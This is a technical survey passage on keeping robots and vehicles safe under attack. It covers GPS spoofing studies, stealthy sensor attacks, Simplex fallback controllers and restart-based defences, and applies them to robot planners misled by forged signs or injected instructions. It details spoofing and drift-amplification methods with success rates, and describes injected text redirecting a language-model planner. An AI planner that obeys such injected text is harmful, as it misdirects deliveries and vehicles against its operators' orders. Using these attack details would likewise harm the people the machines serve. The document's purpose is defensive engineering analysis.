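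*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that makes one estimate of the robot's state for each possible set of compromised sensors. The filter then looks for a command that is safe under all of these estimates. If it finds none, it takes two estimates that disagree and compares each with a third, based only on the sensors they share. It drops either one if it is too far from the third, so that the robot can keep moving. This works only if enough sensors remain after excluding both suspect sets, which requires close to the redundancy needed to recover the state exactly.

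None of these designs helps much if the attacker controls more sensors than the designer allowed for. Suppose the drone is at 98 metres and both sensors falsely read 90. The filter lets the drone advance 2 metres, to the fence, and then another 1.6 metres, through it. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) makes the general point that an estimate of the state can get gradually worse as an attack grows, but a safety guarantee that relies on the estimate can fail all at once.

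### A planner misled by text

The theorem places no condition on the nominal command, so within its assumptions the guarantee also holds when the command comes from an injected instruction. The braking rule for a robot near a wall also works the same way whatever the reason for the command.

Tan and colleagues simulated a case close to this, in which a wheeled vehicle has to stay in a band 6 metres wide. An attacker controls two of its five sensors, the ones that measure its coordinates. A remote controller sees only those two, and the attacker feeds it a false but physically consistent journey. Without the secure filter, the vehicle leaves the band while the controller's data show it following its path. With the filter, which runs on the vehicle and reads all five sensors, the vehicle stays inside, and the filter changes commands only near the edge. The filter doesn't use the controller's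 reasons for a command, so the result should be the same if an injected instruction, rather than false sensor data, misled the controller.

The guarantee holds against injected text only if the text cannot change the filter, the fence or the sensor readings. A planner with permission to edit the fence would defeat the guarantee with one command, and so would an attacker who controlled the computer running the filter, as in the attack on the Unitree humanoid.

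A permitted command must also exist throughout the journey. Whether one exists at any moment depends on the machine's state, not on the planner's current request. But the planner's earlier requests brought the machine into that state. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident* that legitimate-looking goals can lead a humanoid robot to states where its safety filter fails. A misled planner can therefore still matter, even though the theorem puts no condition on its commands.

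The larger gap is that the guarantee covers only what the safe set describes. If the crowded roof and the empty one from the landing attacks were both inside the fence, the filter would allow a landing on either. Someone could draw another fence around the crowded roof, but the drone would need to detect the people on it, possibly with only its camera. *GUARDIAN* (2026) extends safety filters to machines that estimate their state with a learned perception model, and seeks a command that is safe for every state consistent with the attacked measurements. This helps when an attack distorts the state estimate, but not when a sign changes only the goal.

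A fence puts a crude limit on misdirection. The real drone's fence was a square with 6-metre sides, so no instruction could have sent it more than about 8.5 metres from where it should have been. The same kind of limit is nearly useless for a hospital robot confined to one floor, because Station 101 and Station 103 are both on that floor.

### Acting on every plausible instruction

A robot could try to handle conflicting instructions the way the filter handles conflicting sensors. It would list every instruction that might be genuine and take only actions acceptable under all of them.

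In the hospital, the operator has ordered the robot to go to Station 101, but a notice on the wall directs it to Station 103. If at most one of these instructions is wrong, this resembles the drone with two position sensors, and the robot cannot tell which to believe. It can still start, because both instructions require it to collect the medicine from Desk A and carry it along the same corridor. Where the routes split, it should go to 103 if the notice is genuine and 101 if it is forged. Since it cannot tell, its only remaining option is to stop, if stopping is acceptable at all.

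The fence example avoided this because its two limits were nested. A drone that advances at most 0.4 metres also advances at most 2.0 metres, so the more cautious command satisfied both limits. Destinations don't nest this way, because a trip to one nurse station is not a more cautious version of a trip to another.

Prohibitions do behave like fences. If one source tells a robot to keep out of Ward B and another tells it to stay below half a metre per second, it can obey both. A designer could therefore let text from the surroundings add restrictions but never destinations or permissions. If the robot enforced this rule outside the language model, an injected instruction could not give it a new goal. But the robot would ignore a genuine notice that Station 101 had moved, and an attacker could still stop it with a forged notice that all robots must stay where they are.

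Plausible instructions are also much harder to limit than plausible sensor states. If one of eight sensors may be false, there are at most eight plausible states, and the equations of motion usually eliminate some of them. An attacker can print plausible instructions and post as many as fit on the walls, and no equation can eliminate any of them. A single instruction that conflicts with the operator's order leaves the robot no option but to stop, which is itself harmful if the robot is carrying urgent medicine.

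The robot could stop briefly and ask the operator through a channel that the attacker does not control. A short wait is acceptable under both instructions, so this fits the rule. But the operator then decides where the medicine goes, and protection against misdirection depends on that channel.

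## How far a spoofed satellite position can divert a route

A geofence doesn't stop a misled drone from flying to the wrong place inside it. Attacks on road navigation cause harm more like that of a false instruction, because the car stays on ordinary roads with its controls working but ends up somewhere its driver or owner didn't choose. The attacker imitates civilian GPS signals, which carry nothing that proves where they come from, so a receiver can lock on to a stronger imitation.

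### Drivers led to the wrong destination

Suppose a visitor drives out of the Lincoln Tunnel in New York, following a phone app to the Empire State Building. An attacker makes the phone compute a false position a few streets away. The app keeps the same destination but works out a new route from the false position and announces the turns. The driver makes those turns from the tunnel exit and arrives somewhere else.

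Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, give this example and explain that the attack is hard because every turn the app announces has to exist on the real road, or the driver will notice. Their software searches a street map for false positions that meet this condition. It keeps the false position within 400 metres of the real one and the false speed within 20% of the real speed.

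A software search on 600 real taxi trips in Manhattan and Boston found at least one usable false route for every trip. A single shift of position gave an average of 335 false routes per trip. About 40% of the trips could end up 500 metres off the original route. An attacker who wants to divert the car to a particular place has less choice. In Manhattan, the attacker could typically reach 70% of the map squares within 500 metres of the original route, but only 20% of those within 2 kilometres. For 599 of the 600 trips, the search also found a route with a stretch against the traffic, where a misdirected car could easily have an accident.

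The researchers' transmitter cost $223 and worked from up to 40 or 50 metres away. In two night-time road tests, one researcher drove, following Google Maps' directions exactly, while another ran the attack from the back seat. The car ended up 2.1 kilometres from its destination after nine minutes in one test, and 2.5 kilometres from it after five minutes in the other.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether other drivers would notice the diversion by asking 40 people to deliver packages in a driving simulator. They told participants that the study was testing the simulator's usability. Each person drove the same trip up to four times, in progressively better visibility. The false route used a highway and the correct one only local roads, yet 38 of the 40 went to the wrong destination every time. One of the other two saw a highway and a petrol station where the app showed a local road and no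 petrol station, then checked the street names. The other also noticed the highway.

The study used only one route, through a simulated Budapest that the participants didn't know. One participant said that in a simulator "you are afraid of nothing", so people may be more careful in a real car. But almost all the participants noticed when the phone lost its signal for about 30 seconds at the start of the attack, and they carried on because they had seen GPS fail before.

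### Adding motion sensors

A car or phone also has sensors that false radio signals don't affect. A gyroscope measures turning, an accelerometer measures changes in speed, and a magnetometer works as a compass. In *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems*, Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir (2019) tested whether checking GPS against these sensors would expose a diversion. Their attacker is the driver, for example an employee driving a cash van that the employer tracks. The driver can't tamper with the tracking device but can surround it with false signals.

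In this attack, the device reports a route to the assigned destination while the driver takes a different one with matching turns and bends. Narain and colleagues used recordings of about 140 real drives to decide how closely the routes had to match. They allowed differences of 5.5 degrees in each turn and 2.8 degrees in the curve of the road. Between turns, the real stretch could be 0.2 to 3.3 times as long as the reported one, because phone accelerometers measure distance poorly. They spoofed the magnetometer with two small coils attached to the phone.

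In simulations of 1,000 trips in each of ten cities, the driver could get as far as 30 kilometres from the assigned destination without an alarm on at least 10% of the trips in every city. Regular street grids, as in Chicago and Manhattan, made it easier to find matching routes. Narain and colleagues also drove ten real diversions of 0.7 to 2.1 kilometres, sending the false GPS signal through a cable to avoid disturbing other drivers. All ten succeeded, with sensor errors similar to those of ordinary drives.

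They then repeated the simulations with tighter tolerances, such as 1.4 degrees for a turn and 0.6 to 1.6 times the reported length for a stretch. Far fewer trips allowed a diversion of more than 5 kilometres, but sensors this accurate are bulky, use a lot of power and cost thousands of dollars. Assigning the driver a route with unusual bends and turns, which few other streets match, worked better and needs no new hardware.

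### How much error an alarm lets through

These experiments count the diversions that one search program found, so a better program might find more. Control theory can give an upper limit. An anomaly detector, like the thermostat's alarm, goes off when a measurement differs from its prediction by more than a threshold. Engineers then calculate the attacker's reachable set, which here means all the states that an attack could cause without setting off the alarm. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* (Murguia, Shames and colleagues, 2018) proposes measuring security by the size of this set and by its distance from the nearest state that would damage the system.

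In one dimension the calculation is short. Let *e*(*k*) be the distance in metres between a vehicle's true position and its estimated position after *k* readings. Suppose that

*e*(*k*+1) = *a* · *e*(*k*) + *d*, with |*d*| ≤ 0.5

Here *d* is the error that the attacker adds at each reading, which the threshold limits to half a metre. The number *a* is the fraction of the old error that remains at the next reading. If the error starts at zero and the attacker always pushes as hard as possible in the same direction, then for any *a* other than 1

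*e*(*k*) = 0.5 × (1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^(*k*−1)) = 0.5 × (1 − *a*^*k*) / (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.9, the error cannexceed 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 metres. At 5 metres, a tenth of the error disappears at each reading, which equals the half metre the attacker adds. With *a* = 1, none of the error disappears, so the sum is 0.5 × *k*, which grows without limit.

| Readings | Error if *a* = 0.9 | Error if *a* = 1 | Error if *a* = 1.1 |
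|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 m | 5 m | 8 m |
| 30 | 4.8 m | 15 m | 82 m |
| 60 | 4.99 m | 30 m | 1,517 m |

With one reading per second and *a* = 1, the hidden error can reach 1.8 kilometres after an hour. The alarm still limits how fast the error grows, so it delays the harm, as the thermostat's alarm did.

The value of *a* depends partly on physics. Normally, each new measurement corrects part of the old error. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows that an attacker who can read and rewrite every sensor can cancel this correction. The old error then changes only according to the machine's dynamics. If a room is warmer than its thermostat's estimate, it loses heat faster than predicted, so the error shrinks and *a* is below 1. But a car three metres to the left of its estimated position stays three metres to the left, so *a*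 is 1.

Many of the published limits don't cover the second case. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, calculate finite sets only for systems in which errors die away by themselves, and note that otherwise the error may grow forever. To limit a car's position error permanently, the designer needs a source of position that the attacker doesn't control. If matching laser scans to a map removes a tenth of the error at each reading, *a* is 0.9 again.

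### Attacks that imitate false alarms

The choice of threshold is a compromise, since noise sometimes triggers false alarms. GPS World describes a test for spoofing that sets its threshold at the largest value seen in ordinary driving. Tall buildings block and reflect satellite signals, so ordinary values vary much more between them. The threshold there has to be higher, which lets an attacker introduce larger errors without triggering the alarm.

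Noise also makes an attack that never triggers the alarm slightly suspicious, because a long run without alarms is unusual for a detector that normally gives one false alarm in every hundred readings. Hashemi and colleagues therefore distinguish zero-alarm attacks, which stay below the threshold, from hidden attacks, which trigger the alarm exactly as often as noise normally does.

The error a hidden attack can cause has no limit, even when *a* is below 1. The alarm rate depends on how often readings cross the threshold, not on how far, so an attacker who keeps 99 out of every 100 readings below it can make the other one as false as they like. With *a* = 0.9, a single false jump of 1,000 metres still leaves an error of about 350 metres ten readings later. A jump of 10,000 metres would leave ten times that error and still raise only one alarm. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the reachable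 set is the entire state space.

They, like Murguia and Ruths, therefore calculate smaller sets that leave out the most extreme readings. These sets are useful for comparing designs, but they don't limit what an attacker can do. Hashemi and colleagues point out that the probability attached to such a set is not the probability that the machine stays inside it.

All this assumes that the software keeps using readings that triggered the alarm. Self-driving cars often discard such readings, but this gives the attacker another way to attack.

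### When the false sensor displaces the true one

Self-driving cars usually estimate their position by combining data from several sources, which engineers call sensor fusion. The most common method, a Kalman filter, predicts the car's position from the motion sensors, then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new measurement. The correction is larger when the filter's estimate is uncertain and the measurement is supposed to be precise. If a measurement is too far from the prediction, the filter discards it as an outlier or gives it less weight.

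In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) attacked the fusion software of Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's self-driving system. The software combines GPS and motion sensors with laser scans matched to a detailed map. The attacker follows the car and falsifies only GPS, to push the car sideways. The car leaves the road after drifting a little over 90 centimetres and enters the oncoming lane after 2.4 metres.

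Fusion usually kthe deviation small. Shen and colleagues searched for the most effective attack at each moment of a recorded drive, and 71% of the resulting deviations were less than 50 centimetres. But a few exceeded two metres, and in all of those the error grew exponentially. This happened when the filter's uncertainty was unusually high, so it made large corrections towards the false GPS position. Once the estimate had moved far enough, the filter rejected the accurate laser position as an outlier. In the equation, the laser scanner had kept *a* below 1 until the outlier test excluded its data.

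An outside attacker can't see when the filter is uncertain, so they first probe for such a moment by applying a small, constant offset until the car visibly drifts, by 0.3 metres for example. They then multiply the offset every second. At a factor of 1.2, an offset of half a metre grows to more than three metres in ten seconds.

Shen and colleagues tested the attack on six recordings of real drives. When it could last two minutes and used the best settings for each recording, it took the car off the road at least 97% of the time and put it in the oncoming lane at least 91.3% of the time. With settings an attacker could work out in advance, the rates were 84.2% and 80.7%.

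A deviation of two or three metres can kill people here, whereas Zeng and colleagues' test car went more than two kilometres off course without an accident. A limit in metres is therefore useful only if the designer says whether it should prevent accidents or wrong routes.

Later work found that the attack's success also depends on how the car is moving. In *The Ghost Navigator*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) timed the attack for moments when the car was accelerating or cruising at high speed. This raised the success rate from 59.5% to 82% for leaving the road and from 45.5% to 73.5% for entering the oncoming lane. The lower figures are for the 2020 attack, which did much worse in these tests than in the original study, so the rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation Against GPS Spoofing* (2025) describes an attack that gets past the usual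 outlier test and drives the car off the road, and examines how to detect spoofing and still estimate the position.

Some defences use information that the spoofed signal doesn't contain. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes using the camera's view of the lane markings, which should show a car drifting sideways whatever position its GPS reports. For aircraft, *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* uses the autopilot's reaction to a false position. When the autopilot corrects the aircraft's course, the motion sensors register a brief movement that is missing from the false signal.

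### No forecast for the next order

An operator's orders can't be predicted from physics, so a detector would need another way to forecast them. A hospital could base the forecast on past deliveries. But if Station 103 receives medicine every day, an injected order to go there would look normal, and a threshold strict enough to flag it would also flag many genuine orders.

If the planner accepts one false destination, the robot will travel all the way there with accurate sensors and no further deception, so the attacker doesn't have to build up an error half a metre at a time. The reachable set of a stealthy instruction is therefore every destination the operator might plausibly have chosen.

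Genuine changes of plan cause the same problem as false alarms. Suppose staff redirect one delivery in a hundred, and an alarm sounds whenever the destination differs from the original order. If they get used to dismissing this alarm, as the drivers in the simulator dismissed the lost signal, an attacker could occasionally redirect a delivery to anywhere in the building without standing out.

A monitor can also watch the commands to the motors, whatever the source of the deception. In *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023) calculate a set of commands for a system of three water tanks. If a command falls outside the set, a stealthy attack is driving the system towards a dangerous state. They tested the method only in simulation. A monitor like this might catch an injected instruction that makes a robot drive dangerously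 fast, but it wouldn't catch one that sends the robot to Station 103 instead of Station 101, because both trips use the same speeds and turns.

### Maps, detour budgets and the original order

Without a forecast, a designer can still compare the robot's behaviour with things that don't change when someone puts up a sign.

One of these is a digital map. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could use its cameras to check landmarks and street signs against the map, much as the two alert drivers did. This would limit the error in the vehicle's position to the accuracy of the visual matching, about three metres in the work they cite. But a robot sent to Station 103 by a forged notice has the correct position, and everything it passes matches the map. Checking the map could expose a notice that puts Station 101 on the wrong corridor, but not one that falsely says the station has closed. An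 attacker could also fool the camera check with false signs, but would have to replace a lot of them.

A detour budget limits how much longer a trip can be than necessary. Narain and colleagues apply such a limit to the attacker's reported route, which must be no more than 20% longer than the shortest one to look plausible. As a defence, the robot would stop or call the operator once the distance travelled plus the shortest remaining distance to the authorized destination exceeded 120% of the original shortest route.

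On a straight 10-kilometre trip, the budget is 12 kilometres. A vehicle that strays sideways gets furthest from the road if it uses 6 kilometres to reach a point level with the middle of the trip and keeps 6 for the rest. By Pythagoras, it is then √(6² − 5²) ≈ 3.3 kilometres from the road. Alternatively, it could overshoot the destination by 1 kilometre and use the last kilometre to come back. The budget caps misdirection however persuasive the injected text is. It would also limit the time lost to an attack that sends an ambulance round in circles. Zeng and colleagues' software could arrange this kind of attack for at least 85% of the taxi trips.

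The 120-metre cap is too loose for the hospital. If Station 101 is 100 metres from the pharmacy and Station 103 is 8 metres further on, the robot could go to 103, hand the medicine to the wrong nurse and return to 101 after travelling only 116 metres. A tighter cap would catch this, but would also stop the robot whenever a trolley or a closed door forced it to take a longer route.

A detour budget also depends on a trustworthy position. In the simulations by Narain and colleagues, every reported route respected the 20% limit while the real car could be 30 kilometres away. Injected text alone does not alter the position measurements, so the budget should work better against a false sign than against false satellite signals. An attacker who can both inject text and spoof satellite signals could get round the budget.

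The strictest substitute is the original order. A component that the planner can't alter keeps a copy of the authorized destination and blocks any other, so there's no need to decide how large a deviation is suspicious. The component should compare station numbers directly instead of querying a language model again, because the text of a notice can't change the result of testing whether 103 equals 101.

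The comparison protects only what the order specifies. If the operator asks for delivery to "the nearest free nurse station", a forged notice that 101 is busy can change the destination without contradicting the order. After a genuine change, such as a patient moving to another ward, the update to the stored copy has to come through a channel that the attacker can't use, for instance as a digitally signed mission.

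## A fallback controller that overrules hostile commands

In the attacks on satellite navigation, false signals made a vehicle misjudge its position, which led to wrong commands. Other methods in control theory allow for the command itself being wrong, whatever the cause, and are used to work out when a second controller has to take over. These methods suit injected instructions better, because a planner misled by a sign can give a harmful command even when every sensor reading is accurate.

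### Two controllers and a switch

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Crenshaw (2008), it switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, combining the abilities of the first with the safety of the second.

The high-performance controller does the useful work and may be too complicated to verify. In a robot that takes orders in plain language, it would be the planner and the software that turns its plans into motion. The high-assurance controller is the fallback, which is simple enough to verify and may do nothing except brake. A switch monitors the machine's state and selects which controller is in control.

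Engineers call a state admissible if it breaks no safety rule, and recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the machine in admissible states from then on. The recoverable states form a safe set. The switch lets an untrusted command through only if the machine will still be in this set at the next check.

For a machine with linear equations of motion, a standard optimization finds a fallback controller and a set of recoverable states together. It produces a function *V* that measures how far the machine is from a resting state and that always shrinks under the fallback controller. If every state with *V* below 1 is admissible, every such state is recoverable, because *V* can't rise to 1. Engineers have used this method for designs as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance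 of Autonomous CPS* that nonlinear machines have no comparably direct method, which has kept Simplex from wider use.

Sha's design dealt with software faults. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapted it to deliberate attacks after the Stuxnet worm showed that outsiders could get into industrial control systems.

### The last moment to brake

Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle when a sign misleads its planner into commanding full throttle, which accelerates the vehicle at 2 metres per second squared. The switch checks the vehicle's state every 0.2 seconds, so a command it lets through stays in force for that long. The fallback controller can then brake at 5 metres per second squared.

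If *v* is the speed, *a* the hostile acceleration, *T* the time for which it lasts and *b* the braking, the vehicle needs this much room to stop:

*D* = *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / 2*b*

During the 0.2 seconds of throttle, the vehicle covers 2.04 metres and speeds up to 10.4 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes another 10.4² / 10 ≈ 10.8 metres, so *D* is about 12.9 metres. If the gap is shorter than this when the switch checks it, the switch must block the command and brake immediately.

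As with the robot near a wall, the calculation doesn't depend on the reason for the command. The vehicle would still stop in time even if the most effective sign had an attack success rate of 100%.

The hostile command itself adds little to the room the vehicle needs, which would have been 12 metres even if it had merely coasted for those 0.2 seconds. Speed and delay matter much more. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle would need just under 4 metres under the same attack. At 10 metres per second, it would need 25.4 metres if the hostile throttle lasted a full second.

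### A fallback that nobody has verified

Mehmood and colleagues remove the need to verify the fallback controller in advance. In their black-box version, the fallback controller proposes a complete sequence of commands, and a trusted decision module checks that particular sequence before the machine relies on it. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller adds a series of commands that should bring the machine to safety afterwards.
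3. The decision module uses a model of the machine to predict what the whole sequence would do, including the effect of any disturbances.
4. If the machine would stay safe throughout, and would remain safe if the last command were repeated for ever, the module stores the sequence in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module deletes it from the list.

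The machine starts with a safe sequence in storage, and the module replaces the stored sequence only with another safe one. Every command the machine executes therefore comes from a safe sequence, whatever the two controllers propose. This holds even if a controller crashes or the check takes too long, because the module can keep using the stored sequence.

In the vehicle example, the stored sequence would brake the vehicle to a standstill and keep it there. Suppose the gap is 15 metres and the misled planner commands full throttle at every step.

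| Time | Speed | Gap | Room needed for 0.2 s of throttle | Command carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 10.0 m/s | 15.00 m | 12.86 m | Throttle |
| 0.2 s | 10.4 m/s | 12.96 m | 13.78 m | Brake |
| 0.4 s | 9.4 m/s | 10.98 m | 11.52 m | Brake |
| 0.6 s | 8.4 m/s | 9.20 m | 9.46 m | Brake |
| 0.8 s | 7.4 m/s | 7.62 m | 7.60 m | Throttle |

The last row shows that after braking, the module accepts the planner's commands again once a proposed sequence is safe. This is deliberate, since a single bad command shouldn't disable a robot for long. But if the planner keeps commanding throttle, the vehicle will stop less than 6 centimetres from the obstacle, which is technically safe but would frighten a pedestrian. A designer would want a safety margin, and perhaps a rule that the planner stays disconnected after several refusals.

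Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the decision module never overrules the advanced controller if all the components are ideal and every proposed command leaves the machine recoverable. They consider this proof necessary because a module that rejected every command would also satisfy the safety theorem. In one of their case studies, neural networks steer 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two of them collide without the decision module, but with it they all get across and stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

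The designer must still find a safe way for each machine to end its sequence. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and a group of fixed-wing aircraft could circle without crossing paths until a human intervenes. A hospital robot can usually stop where it is, unless it is in a lift doorway.

### When the attacker owns the computer

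Both versions of Simplex assume that the attacker can't tamper with the switch, which would be false if the switch ran on a hijacked computer like the Unitree humanoid's. Abdi, Chen and colleagues designed a defence for this situation in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (2018). They assume that an attacker can take over all the ordinary software as soon as the machine connects to the outside world, and rely on the machine's inertia to limit the damage before the next restart.

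A separate timer, which the main processor can't switch off, restarts the computer. Clean software loads from read-only storage while the network and debugging ports stay closed. During this protected interval, a fallback controller steadies the machine and another program calculates a safety window, which is how long the machine would stay safe and recoverable whatever commands it received. That program sets the timer so that the next restart will finish before the window closes. The timer accepts only one setting per cycle, so an attacker who gets in later can't postpone the restart. The ports open and normal work resumes only after the timer is set. If the machine is too close to danger for the window to be useful, the fallback controller stays in control longer.

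The program calculates the window from the machine's reachable set under the full range of every motor. The calculation covers a hostile instruction as well as malicious code, because an injected instruction can't push the motors outside that range.

Abdi and colleagues tested the design on a small two-rotor helicopter attached to a stand and on a simulated warehouse heating system.

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
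|---|---|---|
| Longest safety window | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Time for a restart | 0.39 s | 0.39 s |
| Share of time available for normal work | 51.2% | 99.9% |

The warehouse takes so long to overheat that restarts take almost no time away from normal operation, while the helicopter spends about half its time restarting or recovering. Abdi and colleagues also built a version that uses a hardware feature called TrustZone to keep the safety programs in a protected part of the processor. Switching to that part takes less than 12 microseconds and replaces the repeated restarts, which raises the helicopter's share of time in normal operation to 85.1%.

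In the harshest test, a malicious program turned off the helicopter's motors immediately after every protected interval. The guarantee against accidents held, and the helicopter never hit the surface below, but the attack kept it from making any progress along its route.

Restart time matters a great deal for a vehicle. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the design, explains that the motors keep following the last command while the computer restarts. If that command was full throttle, a 0.39-second restart raises the vehicle's stopping distance from 12.9 to 15.7 metres, before allowing any time for normal driving. With a 10-second restart, the vehicle would need 290 metres to stop. The fallback controller therefore belongs on a small board of its own rather than on a computer large enough to run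 a language model.

Restarting is also less effective against an injected instruction than against a computer virus. It clears any hostile text from working memory, but the sign is still on the wall, and the reloaded planner will read it again. Abdi and colleagues accept that an attacker may return after every restart, and their guarantee covers each new attempt. Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling Secure Boot for Real-Time Restart-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that existing restart designs don't prevent an attacker from altering stored code so that an attack survives the reboot. If a robot saves notes about its surroundings, hostile text in them could survive in the same way.

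### Moving the target instead of taking over

Simplex replaces a dangerous command with something quite different, often an emergency stop. A reference governor is gentler. It sits between whoever sets the target, such as a position or speed, and an ordinary controller that steers towards it, and it moves the target only as far as the constraints allow:

applied target = old target + κ × (requested target − old target)

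The governor picks the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the predicted motion would break no constraint if the applied target then stayed fixed. Setting κ = 0 keeps the old target, which has already been checked, so there is always at least one safe choice, provided the governor's model of the machine is right. A related device, the command governor, picks the safe target nearest to the request, even if that target is off the straight line between the old and requested targets.

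Suppose a robot is at the 10-metre mark of a corridor with a wall at 21 metres, and its controller overshoots by a tenth of each move. An injected instruction sets the target at 35 metres. With κ = 1, the robot would try to move 25 metres. With κ = 0.4, it would move 10 metres, overshoot by one metre and just reach the wall, so the governor sets the target at 20 metres.

If the instruction instead puts the target at 18 metres, outside the wrong nurse station, the predicted motion breaks no constraint, so the governor sets κ = 1 and passes the hostile target on unchanged.

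### How much of the machine an attacker may control

Other work on false commands assumes that an attacker has compromised some of the actuators and the defender still controls the rest. Most of these results assume a limit on how much the attacker controls, much as results on sensor spoofing assume a limit on the number of false sensors.

Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019), in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, assume an attacker can send false commands of any size to at most *r* actuators and falsify readings from at most *s* sensors. They prove that the defender can recover the machine's state if and only if the state can still be worked out after removing any 2*s* sensors and treating the commands to any 2*r* actuators as unknown. Recovering the state doesn't give the defender back control of the attacked actuators.

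*Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees* (Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas, 2022) assumes that the designer knows which actuators are vulnerable and that the others are secure. An alarm monitors how fast the machine approaches the edge of its safe set, and when it sounds, the secure actuators switch to a protective control law. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated drone with one attacked motor. It proves that the alarm never misses an attack that could force the machine out of the safe set, though the alarm may sometimes sound without one. By design, the alarm ignores any attack that can't do this, such as one that sends a robot to the wrong nurse station.

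Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2019), in *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems*, divide up the strength of the actuators instead of their number. The attacker can use a share α of the available force and the defender has the rest. Let ρ be the factor by which a deviation grows at each step if nobody corrects it. For machines with ρ of at least 1 whose deviations grow without oscillating, no defence can keep the state inside its limits for ever once

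α > 1 / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 1, an attacker with more than half the force can't be resisted. With ρ = 1.5, the threshold falls to 40%. Attacks below the threshold may also succeed, because Trodden and colleagues prove only that those above it can't be resisted.

A misled planner breaks all these restrictions, since it commands every wheel at full strength. Simplex can cope with this because it gives the planner control of all the actuators until the switch acts, then hands them all to the fallback controller. The switch therefore has to disconnect the planner completely. If the planner's hostile throttle command stayed on while the vehicle braked, the net deceleration would drop from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, and the stopping distance would rise from 12.9 to about 20.1 metres.

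### When the latest command is the false one

A fallback can also fail if it relies on a command that the attacker has already altered. *Networked Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems subject to malicious attacks* (Lucia, Sinopoli and Franzè, 2016) describes a controller that sends commands to a machine over the internet. When the controller detects an attack, it cuts the connection and sets up a new encrypted one. In the meantime, the machine repeats the last command it received. The controller chooses every command so that the machine can safely repeat it until the new connection is ready.

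This guarantee fails if the attacker has corrupted the latest command. Lucia and colleagues therefore add two checks at the actuator. One tests whether an incoming command belongs to the set allowed at that moment, and the other whether the machine's state has moved as expected. If the first check fails, the actuator repeats the previous command. If the second fails, a harmful command has already got through, so the actuator applies no force until a secure connection is restored. The designers have to make sure beforehand that the machine can survive this period without control.

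In one simulated attack, the controller sent −4.91 and the attacker changed it to −2.91. The first check accepted −2.91 because it was also an allowed command. The second check detected the change one step later, when the machine had made less progress than it should have. The state stayed within its limits throughout.

The local check at the actuator is worth copying in a robot, but encryption wouldn't help against a misled planner, because the hostile command would come from the planner itself and arrive unaltered over the secure connection. The second check is also weaker here because it compares the machine's motion with the controller's planned motion, and a robot heading to the wrong station is moving exactly as planned.

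### What the text must not reach

The stopping-distance guarantee survives an injected instruction only if the text can't affect the state estimate, the switch, the brakes or the obstacle model.

An error in the state estimate can cause a collision. If the vehicle's measured distance to the obstacle is 3 metres too long, the switch lets the hostile throttle command through with less than 10 metres of real room, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 5.5 metres per second. A printed sign doesn't alter a laser measurement, but some robots' software turns measurements into a written description for the planner. The fallback controller should read the sensors directly, because if it relied on this description it would be exposed to any false text in it.

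Like the drone's fence, the switch must be inaccessible to the planner, and it is safest on separate hardware. Abdi and colleagues point out that the cores of an ordinary processor share so many resources that full isolation requires two boards.

An injected instruction can send the vehicle somewhere its brakes work less well, even though it can't weaken the brakes themselves. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the vehicle needs 23.7 metres to stop, so a switch that still allows for 12.9 will act too late. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha make the more general point that Simplex may fail when physical failures change how a machine moves, because Simplex's designers planned for an undamaged machine. The switch should be set for the worst surface, slope and load the planner could choose, rather than those of the authorized route.

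The obstacle model is the hardest part to protect. The 12.9-metre figure is for a stationary obstacle. If another vehicle is approaching at 10 metres per second, it covers 22.8 metres before the controlled vehicle stops, so the gap has to be at least 35.7 metres. The switch therefore needs information about what is ahead and how it might move, which a vision-language model could help supply. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose putting a Simplex layer underneath systems that use such models. In their design, the models help build an explicit description of the surroundings but never control the machine directly. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors inevitably carry over into this description.

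So a sign stating that the figures on the crossing are cardboard cut-outs could mislead both the planner and the fallback controller. A laser scanner can't be misled this way, because it measures the distance to solid objects and doesn't read text. A fallback controller that avoids every solid object the scanner detects will sometimes brake for a cardboard figure or a plastic bag, but words can't make it drive into a person. Telling an empty roof from a crowded one is harder for a laser scanner, so this solution suits a car better than the drone that has to choose a landing site.

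If all four parts are protected, the vehicle won't hit any obstacle that the model covers, however long the attack lasts. It may still go to the wrong place, because the formula for *D* includes the speed, the delay and the strength of the engine and brakes, but not the destination.

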